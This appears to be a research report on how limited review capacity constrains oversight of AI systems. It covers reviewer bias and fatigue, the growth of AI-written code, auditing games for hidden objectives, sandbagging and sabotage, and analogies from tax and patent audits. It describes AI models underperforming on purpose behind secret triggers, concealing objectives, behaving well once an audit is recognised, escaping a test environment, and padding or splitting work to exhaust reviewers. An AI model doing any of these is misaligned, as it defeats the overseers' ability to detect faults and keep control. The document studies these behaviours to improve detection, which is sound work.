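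At that rate, the participants did about 1,700 hours of research in total. Those with suggestions were right 73% of the time and those without were right 74% of the time, while accepting every AI answer would have scored 75%. On average, the research made people more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. This also happened to the participants who could earn an extra $15 for each correct answer.

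Extra review hours therefore may not bring q back up if the reviewer starts from the system's answer. Another ten people did the research without seeing the AI's answers, and they also averaged 73%. Two scored 88% and 90%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, but two others did worse than nearly everyone. An overseer could have reviewers reach their own view first, though this seems to work much better for some people than for others.

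An earlier experiment with 192 people gives some support to debate. Participants who read the model's arguments for both possible answers were more accurate on questions where the model was wrong, but not overall. Recchia and colleagues caution that they tested only simple methods and that their results provide little evidence about scalable oversight in general. The errors in these experiments were unintended, so the results show a bias in reviewers but give no evidence of strategy by the AI.

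### A model of tired reviewers

Reviewers also have a limit on how many decisions they can make well. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, an AI guard gives each action a risk score, lets low-scoring actions run and sends the rest to a person. The person's chance of catching a dangerous action depends on how many requests they have already handled:

r(L) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, L − C)).

Here L is the number of earlier requests and C is the number the reviewer can handle before tiring. With C = 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action at first. After 45 requests, the chance of catching one is down to 60%, and from 65 onwards it stays at 20%.

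The simulation uses 125 coding actions, many of them chosen to be hard to classify. If the guard sends the reviewer too few actions, dangerous ones run without review, but if it sends too many, harmless ones tire the reviewer before some of the dangerous ones arrive. The best share to send is therefore less than 100%.

| Requests before the reviewer tires (C) | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if the guard sends everything |
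|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

These figures are based on assumed fatigue rather than measurements of real reviewers. The model also assumes that reviewers don't recover during breaks. Under its formula, five fresh reviewers with a capacity of 25 each would catch every dangerous action if they reviewed 25 actions each. Sending everything for review is therefore harmful only when there are too few reviewers for the number of requests. That is a reason to limit how many approvals a system can request from one person in a sitting, but the limit shouldn't be based on the percentages in the table.

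### More code than people can review

The clearest evidence of growing review work comes from a software company. In June 2025, its technology chief told developers to use AI to double the number of code changes they completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026.

The company did not reach its target until the tenth month. Its total volume of changes grew even more than output per developer, and the median change grew from 35 lines to 61.

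| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed changes, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| Developers acting as reviewers, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Changes with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Changes with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Changes with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Reviewers commented on more changes in total, but the number of changes without comments grew faster. For every 100 changes before, there were 310 afterward. The number that received a written human comment rose from about 39 to about 65, while the number without one rose from 61 to about 245, roughly four times as many. The median reviewer kept writing comments on about three changes a month while approving about twice as many without comment.

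This is mainly an effect of scale. The data give only weak evidence that AI-written changes were individually harder to check. Compared with other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month, they took about 20% longer to get from first human review to completion and received about 9% more comments, but they didn't need more rounds of revision. He and colleagues think the delay comes from a shortage of reviewers, although the AI-written changes may also have been more complex in ways the comparison couldn't account for.

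The share of changes that reversed earlier ones did not rise. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, and suggest that much of the lost human review had not been preventing faults that people quickly notice and undo.

These figures are weaker evidence about hidden faults, because developers reverse a change only after somebody finds something wrong with it. A well-hidden vulnerability would not affect them. He and colleagues add that growth in the total number of changes can dilute the share of reversals, and that their measures miss defects, outages and code that becomes difficult to maintain. They also regard the company as an unusually favourable case, with unlimited spending on AI tools and many new code bases.

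Public AI projects show a smaller change in human review. Bodkin and colleagues examined code repositories from 224 organisations and counted how many proposed changes were formally reviewed by someone other than the author. About 80% of changes without detectable AI use were reviewed this way, the same as in early 2024, before coding agents were in use. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically 8 percentage points lower.

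That gap disappears when the researchers weight the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for much of it. Among contributors they call fleet operators, the review rate dropped below 30%. It was already only about 50% for this group in early 2024, so some of the difference comes from who these people are and what they work on. The results are again consistent with an effect of scale, and they don't show that any agent was trying to avoid review.

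AI can take over some of the reading. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of the developers surveyed used AI to understand proposed changes or guide their review, and 13% to 23% let it write review comments on its own. AI review did not appear to remove the difficulty of coping with more AI-written code. But the survey can't establish cause and effect, and the interviews suggest that developers may turn to AI review because they already have too much to read.

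## What have trial audits of AI models shown about the cost of finding hidden faults?

An *auditing game* lets researchers count the faults that reviewers miss, which is not possible in ordinary work. One team trains a model to have a hidden property, and another tries to find it with limited time and access. Because the researchers know what the property is, they can count misses and false alarms and compare them with the hours or computing the audit used.

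Earlier sections dealt mostly with checks on single pieces of work, but an auditing game tests a check on the model itself. An overseer who could trust a model after one audit could check less of its output, but would need to audit each new version. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) warns that audits take a lot of researchers' time, and that people working without AI help may not keep up as companies develop more models.

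### A hidden objective

In March 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to seek high scores from reward models (the rating predictors used in RLHF), including by exploiting those models' known errors, and not to reveal this objective. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective.

The teams could test the model's behaviour, examine its internal workings or search its training data, depending on their access. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reports that success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without them failed. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that this team could only query the model.

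Marks explains in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (2025) that the training data helped so much because some of the documents more or less stated what was wrong with the model. An auditor who found one understood most of the problem immediately. A company whose model picked up a bad objective by accident would probably have no such document to find.

### Deliberate underperformance

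Companies test models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, before deciding what safeguards they need. A model that deliberately does badly on these tests is *sandbagging*. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team at the UK's AI Security Institute tried to detect sandbagging in five models that a rival team had prepared. Two of the models underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a secret trigger. The trigger let the researchers confirm that these models still had the abilities being tested.

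In an initial trial game, the rival team made only a token effort to hide anything. The auditors had 40 person-hours, caught one of the two underperforming models, became moderately suspicious of the other and raised no false alarms. For the final game, the rival team trained new underperforming models to imitate a weaker model closely, and gave some models harmless odd habits to distract the auditors. The auditors had 160 person-hours and classified only one of the five models correctly. They flagged all three benign models and recommended deploying only one model, which was underperforming.

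The auditors relied mainly on reading transcripts and on trying different prompts to see whether a model's scores jumped. Scores jumped for benign models too, sometimes after prompts unrelated to the task. Probes of the models' internal activations pointed to the underperforming model that the auditors missed. But harmless habits in other models also set off the probes, and the auditors never trusted them enough to act on the results. A tool can therefore give the right answer without saving much work, because auditors also have to spend time checking whether it is reliable.

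In a second phase, the auditors got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. They trained a model on one correct answer to a test question and measured how much its score on the whole test improved. This exposed the underperforming model they had missed and cleared one of the benign ones. But they also wrongly dropped their suspicion of the other underperforming model, so they ended with two right out of five.

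The auditors ran out of time before they could try this method on the hacking test, or on one of the benign models at all. Later analysis showed that it would have raised the second underperforming model's hacking score by 35 percentage points, and it would probably have cleared the benign model. The auditors would then have had four correct verdicts out of five, although Taylor and colleagues caution that success is weak evidence once the researchers know the answers. More hours would probably have helped with these two models, but it is much less clear that they would have helped with the model missed in the first phase, because the auditors found nothing suspicious in its transcripts.

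Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers focus for now on removing underperformance by training models on correct answers to the tests themselves. One example restored full performance in both underperforming models. Such training also raised one benign model's score on science questions by 10 points. An auditor could mistake that gain for a sign of hidden underperformance, but it does no harm if the aim is only to measure the model's full ability.

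The AI Security Institute notes in its summary of the game, *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, that training a model on perfect examples may be infeasible for open-ended tasks, where such examples are hard to write. Outside testers also often lack the access needed to train a model. The institute still wants better detection because a model that hides its abilities may be deceptive in other ways.

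### AI auditors

AI systems can also carry out audits, and researchers can repeat the same audit many times to measure how often it succeeds. Anthropic tested an agent on the hidden-objective game, and it found the objective in 13% of attempts. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised this to 42%. Four independent attempts at 13% each would have a 43% chance of at least one success. Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agent, so the agent may succeed less often on other models.

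Another of Anthropic's agents found seven of ten planted behaviours by holding hundreds of conversations with each model. It produced many possibly worrying transcripts, which a person had to review.

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models on which to test auditing agents. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. The models learned the behaviour from either example conversations or documents describing it, and then received weaker or stronger training against confessing. An agent investigated each model until the agent had written 25,000 tokens (short units of text). It then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right.

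The table compares the easiest and hardest groups of models. The last three rows follow from the success rates, assuming repeated audits are independent.

| | Learned from documents, weaker training against confessing | Learned from conversations, stronger training |
|---|---|---|
| Average success per audit | 51.3% | 22.2% |
| Audits per success | 1.9 | 4.5 |
| Tokens written per success | about 49,000 | about 113,000 |
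| Guesses to check per success | about 19 | about 45 |

A success in the hardest group thus takes more than twice as much work, including the number of guesses somebody has to check. Training models not to confess doesn't explain all of this. For models that had learned from documents, the stronger training only reduced the best tool's success rate from 86.6% to 82.6%. But in the hardest group, no tool improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve made the agent less successful. Sheshadri and colleagues found that noisy tools can distract an agent. For example, when the agent had summaries from another automated auditor, it questioned the model about a third as often and followed up leads it would otherwise have ignored.

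Results also differ widely between behaviours, which averages hide. In one group, the agent found a model's scepticism about AI regulation in 1 of 16 audits when it had to rely on conversation, but in 15 of 16 when another AI model wrote a varied set of prompts for it. Repeating a weak audit can therefore be a poor use of the budget if a better method is available.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) did most of the work before the audit. They used hundreds of models with known planted behaviours to train an add-on that makes other models built from the same base model describe their own behaviour. Once trained, the add-on can be applied quickly to many new models. An agent with the add-on succeeded on 59% of AuditBench audits, against 53% for the next-best tool in their comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues report 58% for their own best tool, so the lead may be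 very small.

Shenoy and colleagues also tried the add-on on models from the two earlier games. A replica of the hidden-objective model admitted 16 of its 52 planted behaviours, compared with two without the add-on, but never stated the objective behind them. The institute's two underperforming models described some kind of underperformance in 33% of their responses, compared with 15.8% for models that didn't underperform. The test didn't include the benign models that had misled the human auditors.

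### When the model doesn't hide

Audits take much less human time if the model doesn't try to hide its faults. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to conceal it, and mixed them with two benign models. An AI auditor generated about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher then had two hours to classify the five models and classified them all correctly.

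The AI auditor's report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had usually flagged the incriminating transcripts of the other two, but it lost that evidence when it summarised thousands of transcripts. The researcher found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. Reading all 2,100 transcripts in two hours would have allowed less than four seconds for each.

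This works when an auditor can tell from a single transcript that something is wrong. If sabotage looks like honest mistakes, the auditor may have to compare a model's average performance across many tasks, and Treutlein and colleagues had not seen their AI auditors do that effectively.

| Game | Auditors and budget | Access | Did the models hide? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Four human teams | Training data for three teams, queries only for the fourth | Yes | Three teams succeeded |
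| Taylor and colleagues, trial | 40 person-hours for five models | Queries | Slightly | One underperforming model missed, no false alarms |
| The same, final game | 160 person-hours for five models | Queries and internal activations | Yes | One of five right |
| The same, second phase | 80 more person-hours | Training as well | Yes | Two of five right |
| Treutlein and colleagues | Two hours for five models, plus an AI auditor | Queries and the models' private reasoning | No | Five of five right |
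| Sheshadri and colleagues | 25,000 tokens per audit | Queries, and internal activations with some tools | Yes | 22% to 51% on average, depending on the models' training |

The human auditors spent 24 minutes per model on the open saboteurs, 8 hours in the institute's trial game and 32 hours in the first phase of its final game, and they did worse as the hours went up. The kinds of fault also differed, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of hiding. But the institute's two games used similar teams and the same kind of fault. In the final game, the auditors had four times as many hours and extra access, but they did worse because more effort went into hiding the fault.

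### How far the results apply to real audits

Auditors in these games know that something may be wrong, and often know roughly what it is. *Distill to Detect* (2026), for instance, told AI auditors to look for a hidden preference and left them to work out what it was for. Marks argues that almost all the work in an audit goes into forming the right hypothesis, and that testing it is relatively easy. If so, even a small hint removes a large part of the work.

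Faulty models may also be much more common in a game than in practice. Suppose an audit flags 60% of faulty models and 10% of sound ones. In the institute's game, where two models in five are faulty, 80% of the flags would be correct. If only one in a hundred were faulty, about 6% would be correct, and the overseer would spend most of the follow-up time on sound models.

Planted faults may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training can leave traces in a model that a fault with more diffuse origins would not. But Taylor and colleagues trained underperformance directly into their models, so the models didn't need to reason about it in writing, where an auditor might have read it. Marks suggests testing auditors on models with problems that users discovered after release, such as the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew for excessive flattery.

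A model that recognises an audit could behave well until the audit ends. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, scored how realistic automated audits looked. Giving the auditor real system prompts, tools and code raised the average score from 4.6% to 32.8% in audits for cheating on coding tasks. The models cheated about as often as before, so the artificial look of the earlier audits doesn't seem to have made these particular models cheat less.

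Real investigators may also get less access than the teams in these games. After OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers investigated for six days. Goyal and colleagues report that they were limited to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. At eight hours a day, the investigation would total 144 person-hours, close to what the institute's auditors had in the first phase of the final game.

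Few of these studies show what a larger budget would achieve. Varying the budget is hard with human auditors, because a team cannot repeat an audit once it knows the answer. AI auditors can repeat one, but researchers usually fix their budget and vary something else. For example, *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) gave each AI auditor 60 turns and varied the resources it could use.

Goyal and colleagues varied an auditor's access to a model's internals, the number of queries it could make and its computing capacity. More queries and computing mattered most for measuring whether a model treated two groups differently. Access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had swapped the model's real answers for others. For detecting lies by language models, access to one internal layer was crucial, and more queries and computing helped modestly. An overseer can therefore make up for limited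 access with more queries and computing, but only for some kinds of fault. The auditor was a small neural network trained on labelled examples, so the results don't show how many hours a human team would need.

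## How have agencies and reviewers coped with growing volume and complexity?

Unlike auditing games, studies of tax and patent offices have no list of planted faults, so researchers need other evidence of what inspectors missed. But these studies show how people behave over years when real money depends on getting past an inspection.

### Audits that missed the hidden income

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits a random sample of taxpayers to estimate how much income people fail to report. Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues (2025), in *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution*, pooled 105,167 of these audits from tax years 2006 to 2013. The auditors found that about 4% of true income was unreported overall, but only 0.6% in the top 0.01% of the income distribution.

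To test whether the richest taxpayers were simply the most honest, the researchers looked at people who had hidden money abroad and disclosed it during a crackdown that began in 2008. Random audits had earlier covered the foreign-account reporting of 98 people who later joined the disclosure programme, and the auditors had flagged fewer than five of them. The sample is small, and it leaves out anyone a random audit had already caught. But close to 7% of the top 0.01% appear on the researchers' lists of likely offshore evaders, far more than the random audits suggested.

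The audits also missed income in businesses whose profits count as their owners' income. An auditor examining an owner usually didn't check whether the business had reported its income properly, especially if the business was complex. A smaller programme randomly audited one type of business, the S corporation, and found about 20% of net income unreported, roughly five times what the audits of owners had detected in such businesses.

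Auditing more owners in the same way would have raised coverage, but the chance that a check finds the fault (q) would have stayed close to zero for these kinds of evasion. Targeted audits, some by specialists, reached 17% of the top 0.01% each year and found unpaid tax equal to at least 1.2% of all the tax the whole group owed, while the random audits had implied less than 0.05%.

Guyton and colleagues explain the pattern by saying that hiding income has a fixed cost, like the single payment that concealed several violations in an earlier example. People with a lot to hide gain most from paying it, and they gain more when audits are frequent, as they are at the top of the income distribution. Allowing for the hidden income raises the estimate of total unreported income by 11% to 29%. It also adds between 9 and 33 percentage points to the top 1%'s share of unreported income, which is otherwise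 11.4%. The range is wide because there is little data on undetected evasion. Guyton and colleagues limit their conclusion to the audit procedures of those years, and they count honest mistakes as evasion.

Taxpayers under-report much less of their income when someone else supplies the evidence to the tax office. IRS estimates from 2016, cited by Guyton and colleagues, put under-reporting at 63% for income with little or no outside reporting and 7% for income with substantial reporting. For wages, which employers report and withhold tax from, it was 1%. These are different kinds of income earned by different people, so the gap isn't all due to reporting. The counterpart for an AI agent would be a log that the surrounding software writes and the agent can't edit.

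### Fewer audits of more complicated partnerships

Partnerships are an example of volume and complexity growing together while the review budget shrinks. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, studied partnerships with at least $100 million in assets and 100 partners. A partnership can own part of another partnership, which can own part of a third, so an auditor may have to follow income through every tier.

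| | Earlier | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Large partnerships filing returns | 7,865 (2007) | 20,052 |
| Audits | 109 (2007) | 54 |
| Audit rate | 1.4% (2007) | 0.3% |
| Large partnerships with 20 or more tiers | 36 (2002) | More than 6,000 |

These figures come from GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2023). If the IRS had kept doing 109 audits a year, growth in the number of returns alone would have cut the audit rate to about 0.5%. The loss of staff caused the rest of the decline. Audits took examiners an average of 345 hours each, so restoring the 2007 rate in 2019 would have taken about 281 audits and 97,000 hours. The IRS did 54 audits that year, which took about 19,000 hours.

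Almost 81% of the audits for 2010 to 2018 changed nothing on the return, more than double the rate for large corporations. An audit can end this way because the return was sound or because time ran out. Audits ended an average of 1,090 days after the return was filed, just short of the three years the law allows. An overseer who only counts clean checks can't tell whether the work was sound or the reviewers ran out of time.

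The value of the audits is also hard to determine. Audits that changed a return lowered reported income by an average of $264,000, according to GAO, but a 2024 study in which the IRS took part found that audits of complex partnerships returned $20 for every dollar spent. The two figures measure different things and probably cover different groups of partnerships, and an adjustment to a partnership's income doesn't show how much tax its partners owe.

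The figures also don't show that partnerships added tiers to defeat auditors, since owners have other reasons for complicated structures. The IRS judged that tax advisers may believe enforcement is weaker for partnerships, which may have encouraged people to use them to evade tax.

The IRS has tried a first step that takes less work than an audit. In October 2023 it wrote to 483 partnerships whose balance sheets contained a discrepancy, asking them to explain or correct it. The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration (TIGTA) reviewed the results in *The IRS Has Yet to Develop a Successful Strategy for Examining Large Partnership Returns* (2026). The IRS got no reply from 163 partnerships and rejected the replies of another 182, so 71% had not resolved the discrepancy. It then decided to audit none of these partnerships, because it lacked staff and too little of the three-year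 period was left.

TIGTA concluded that the letters were good at identifying doubtful returns, but that duplicated steps took up time needed for audits. Partnerships faced no consequences for ignoring their letters. A quick screen like this saves review time only if the overseer reserves enough capacity to follow up on bad answers.

The review budget has since shrunk again. The unit that handles partnerships had 1,079 employees in January 2025 and lost more than a fifth of them by year's end. Across the IRS, examination and collection staff fell from 27,217 in late 2024 to 17,517 in January 2026, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections*.

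Better selection could make up for some of this. The IRS used machine learning to help choose 82 of the largest partnership returns for audit, but most of those audits were still open in December 2025. GAO had criticised the IRS's earlier models because the agency built them without representative samples and had no plan to correct them using audit results. A model like that may keep selecting the same kinds of return, whether or not they contain most of the evasion.

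### People who learn how the check works

The best experimental evidence on adaptation comes from fish markets in Chile, where selling fresh hake is illegal every September. In *Slippery Fish* (2021), Andres Gonzalez-Lira and Mushfiq Mobarak randomly varied the timing and frequency of inspections between markets and sent mystery shoppers to see whether vendors were still selling hake.

Vendors evaded inspections by hiding banned hake or passing it off as frozen hake caught before the ban, which was legal to sell. Inspections worked less well when they followed a predictable schedule. They also worked less well when they were frequent, apparently because vendors had more chances to learn how the inspectors operated. A campaign telling consumers about the ban, which didn't rely on inspectors, was almost as cost-effective as inspections.

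The result about predictability agrees with the inspection games described earlier, in which an inspectee that can see the inspections waits for a safe moment to commit a violation. The result about frequency conflicts with those games, because in them another inspection never helps the violator. The frequency result matters for AI systems in training, because a system can also learn from each check what that check misses.

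Banks have adapted to one regulatory check by supplying the risk estimates it relies on. Regulators require a bank to fund part of its lending with its owners' capital, and a larger part for riskier loans. From 2007, German banks could estimate the risk with their own models instead of using fixed categories, but the supervisor had to approve the models. Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig compared loans under the two systems in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022).

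One paper found that banks systematically under-reported risk, and did so more when they had more to gain. In an earlier version of the paper, the banks' models predicted default rates 0.5 to 1 percentage point below the actual ones. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests they knew the loans were riskier than the models implied. The more detailed rule had given the supervisor more to verify. Large banks, which could afford the models, expanded their lending by taking business from small ones.

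### Less time, more approvals

Patent examiners have an average of 19 hours per application to decide whether an invention is new enough to deserve a patent. The law requires them to grant the patent unless they can state a reason to refuse it. This is the opposite of default rejection, so an examiner who runs out of time before finding one has to grant the patent.

Frakes and Wasserman, in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, measured how review time affects patent examiners' decisions. When the US patent office promotes an examiner to a higher pay grade, it cuts the time allowed per application by 10% to 15%. The researchers followed individual examiners through such promotions, using more than a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a field, so promoted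 examiners shouldn't have received better ones. Some other promotions leave the time unchanged, which helps separate the effect of time from the effect of promotion.

Halving the time a patent examiner had to review an application raised the share of applications granted by as much as 10 to 19 percentage points. Examiners with less time searched less for earlier inventions. They also made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take especially long to write because the examiner has to piece together several earlier documents.

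After these promotions, the inventions that examiners approved were less likely to win patents in Europe and Japan as well, where the offices apply similar standards and spend more on each application. This comparison matters because a rise in grants alone doesn't necessarily mean worse decisions, since examiners with plenty of time might refuse too much. The results are strong evidence that a tighter budget lets more faulty work through when approval is the default. They don't show that applicants slow examiners down on purpose, and examiners get more hours in more complicated fields, which reduces the reward for doing so.

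Giving patent examiners more time might save more money than it costs. According to a review on the legal scholarship site Jotwell, Frakes and Wasserman later estimated that doubling examination time would cost $660 million a year and save more than $900 million in patent applications and lawsuits. The projected saving depends on the earlier results about examiners' mistakes.

Agencies that write regulations must consider public comments, and a court may overturn a rule if they ignore a significant one. Wendy Wagner argues in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010) that this rewards excessive filings, because nothing limits how much a company can submit, the agency has to work through all of it, and groups with fewer resources give up trying to follow. Her case rests mainly on how the law works and on examples. Heavy filing by industry fits her argument, but companies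 would also file more than others because they have more at stake.

### Charging for volume

Patent offices have tried to discourage excessive claims by charging for them. Claims are the numbered statements that define what a patent covers, and an examiner has to assess each one. US applicants pay extra for every claim after the twentieth, and in January 2025 the standard charge rose from $100 to $200 per extra claim.

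A histogram in *Twenty and Done* (2026), a post on the patent law blog Patently-O, shows how closely applicants follow this threshold. The share of US patents with exactly 20 claims rose from 6% in 2005 to 28% in 2025. Some applicants must have cut their claims to 20, but others may have added claims to reach the free limit, and the histogram can't show how many did each.

*Setting and Adjusting Patent Fees During Fiscal Year 2025*, the USPTO's 2024 fee rule, calls the office's fee increases "very effective". In the 2023 fiscal year, 83% of applications contained no extra claims. *Patent Quality and Examination in Europe* (2016) provides some support, reporting that the number of claims in European patents began to fall in 2008, when new claim fees took effect. Neither office had a comparison group that was exempt from the fees, but the timing in Europe makes it likely that the fees at least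 partly caused the decline there.

Applicants can respond by moving the excess into other applications. Europe's patent office could not curb the use of divisional applications, which split one application into several. The USPTO tried to set its charges so that splitting wouldn't save most applicants money. Ten extra claims cost $2,000, the same as the basic fees for a second application. The 3% of applications with more than ten extra claims had an average of 34, which would cost $6,800. Filing two more applications to hold those claims would cost $4,000, before any other fees.

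The written description of the invention has grown too. Patently-O's *The Expanding Patent Document* (2026) examined 7.6 million US applications and found that the average description grew from about 7,600 words in 2005 to more than 13,000 in early 2025, while the number of claims fell. A separate fee for very long applications affects few applicants. There is no evidence that the claim fees caused the longer descriptions. The extra text takes less than half an hour to read at 200 words a minute, but understanding and searching it could add much more work.

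### Charging for long reference lists

US patent applicants must also disclose earlier patents and publications that bear on their invention. About 87% of applications list 50 items or fewer, but a few list thousands or even tens of thousands, many of them clearly irrelevant. The USPTO gives examiners about 80,000 extra hours a year to deal with long lists, at a cost of $10 million. An applicant could bury a damaging item in such a list, as in the earlier example of a required disclosure.

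In 2006 the office proposed that anyone listing more than 20 items should explain why they were relevant. It didn't adopt the proposal, and gave examiners more time instead. Since January 2025 it has charged a fee based on the total number of items:

| Items listed | Total fee | Fee per item at the top of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 50 | None | None |
| 51 to 100 | $200 | $2 |
| 101 to 200 | $500 | $2.50 |
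| More than 200 | $800 | No top; 80 cents for 1,000 items, 8 cents for 10,000 |

The fee stops rising at 201 items, so it gives applicants with the longest lists no reason to trim them unless they can get down to 200 or fewer. An examiner's hour costs about $125 by the office's figures, so $800 pays for a little over six hours.

Crouch nevertheless reports in *Pay to Cite* that the number of references applicants cite fell sharply over the 16 months after the fee began. Crouch expects the decline to continue because many patents issued in that period came from applications filed earlier. The timing suggests that the fee caused the decline, although a simple trend can't rule out other causes.

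Fewer citations don't necessarily mean less work for examiners. When an applicant files a follow-up application, the examiner considers the references from the original one anyway, so the applicant can avoid the fee by not listing them again. The patent lawyers Borella and Rich (2024) point out that this makes essentially no difference to what the examiner must consider. Some of the fall could therefore come from applicants no longer repeating listings that took examiners little time. To show whether the fee works, the office would have to report whether the 80,000 hours have fallen too, and whether applicants now leave out references that matter.

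Some applicants may pay the fee rather than trim their list of references. The National Law Review describes biotechnology applicants who manage large numbers of references under strict disclosure duties. If a lawyer charged $400 an hour, two hours of sorting through such a list would cost $800, as much as the highest fee.

### AI-written reports, code and papers

Patent applicants have to pay somebody to write an application. But AI removes most of the work of writing bug reports, code and research papers, and the people who review them are often volunteers.

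The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, paid people who found security flaws in it. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that the payments would stop at the end of January. More than 15% of reports had once described real flaws, but in 2025 fewer than 5% did, so maintainers went from reading fewer than seven reports for each real flaw to reading more than 20. Many of the bad reports were plausible text written with AI, which took a long time to disprove.

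Ending the payments removes one reason to send a bad report, but also a reason for an expert to spend days looking for a real flaw. The effect would be hard to measure from curl's records alone, because the AI tools people use to find flaws are changing at the same time.

Other projects have restricted who may contribute. In January 2026 tldraw, which makes a drawing tool for websites, began automatically closing code changes from outsiders. Ghostty, a terminal program, adopted a rule that an existing participant must vouch for each newcomer. Both rules protect reviewers' time almost completely from strangers, but they also turn away good work from people nobody in the project knows. Neither would have helped the company in He and colleagues' study, where the extra code came from its own developers.

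STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has combined several rules for its 2027 meeting. It limits each author to five submissions, publishes the submissions with their authors' names, and requires a video for each in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. The programme committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that it adopted the policies because AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

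The public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, at least twice as many as at either of the two previous meetings, which drew about 800 each. The rules therefore didn't keep volume at its old level. They may still have prevented a larger increase or improved the average submission, but we can't tell from the count. A limit of five affects only the most prolific authors, so it doesn't reduce submissions from a large number of people who each send one or two papers.

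The videos also take time to watch, about 280 hours in total if each runs for ten minutes. A good explanation shows that an author understands the argument, which is useful when the author might never have read it closely. But it doesn't show that the proof is correct, because a well-prepared author could clearly explain a proof with a hidden mistake.

### How the remedies compare

The table separates what researchers or agencies have observed from what the designers of each rule hope for.

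| Remedy | Observed | Hoped for or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Fees on extra claims | Fewer claims, and bunching at the free limit | Better examination |
| Fee on long reference lists | Far fewer references cited | Hours saved, with no loss of important references |
| Limit of five papers per author | Total submissions still rose | A smaller rise than without the limit |
| Named authors and vouching | No measured effect on quality | More careful work, because reputations are at stake |
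| Explanation by video | No measured effect on quality | Fewer papers that their authors don't understand |
| Unpredictable inspections | Fewer illegal sales than with predictable ones, in a randomised experiment | The same effect on AI systems |
| More time per item | Fewer doubtful patents granted | Savings greater than the cost |

The evidence is strongest for remedies that don't limit volume. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak assigned inspection schedules at random, and Frakes and Wasserman compared the same examiners before and after the time they were allotted changed. The evidence on fees consists mostly of trends, though the bunching at exactly 20 claims is hard to explain without them. Limits on volume, identity rules and proofs of understanding are so far supported by little more than a plausible argument.

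Unlike limits, fees raise money for more reviewing. They also let an honest applicant with a complicated invention pay and carry on, whereas a limit of five papers forces an author with six good ones to leave one out. But a flat fee is the same for good and bad work. An alternative is a deposit that the sender loses only if the work turns out to be worthless. Suppose a valid bug report earns $500. Someone whose reports are valid 5% of the time expects to earn $25 from each, so either a $26 fee or a $27 deposit makes sending them unprofitable. A careful researcher whose reports are valid half the time would lose $26 per report to the fee, but only $13.50 on average to the deposit. Deposits work only if reviewers can tell worthless work from good work, and reviewers still have to read whatever arrives.

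These rules work on an AI system only if someone bears the burden they impose. A fee has no effect on a model unless its training or its operator's budget includes it. An operator can easily get around a per-account limit by running a thousand copies under different names, so the limit has to apply to the operator. Requiring an explanation of the work takes a human author time and shows whether that person has understood it, but a model can produce a fluent explanation with very little compute.

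## How should a fixed review budget be spent?

Because an AI system can easily create extra work for reviewers, an overseer needs to compare review policies by how the system would respond to them.

Suppose the 200 items in the earlier example, which need an hour each on average, consist of 140 straightforward items that need half an hour each and 60 intricate ones that need two hours and ten minutes each. The review budget is still 100 hours, and checking everything would still take 200. A completed check still has an 80% chance of finding a fault if there is one.

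### Four policies and the system's best response

The overseer could review items fully in the order they arrive and accept whatever is left when time runs out. It could commit to checking each item with 50% probability and accept the rest unread. It could give every item half an hour and refuse anything a reviewer can't show to be sound in that time. Or it could give the AI a quota of 100 review hours, deduct the time each check takes, and refuse everything once the quota is gone.

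The table shows the chance that each policy stops a faulty straightforward item.

| Policy | Original items | System adds 200 sound half-hour items | System splits the fault across two pieces | System pads straightforward items to match intricate ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review in order | 0% if the fault comes last | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random sampling | 40% | 27% | 20% | 18% |
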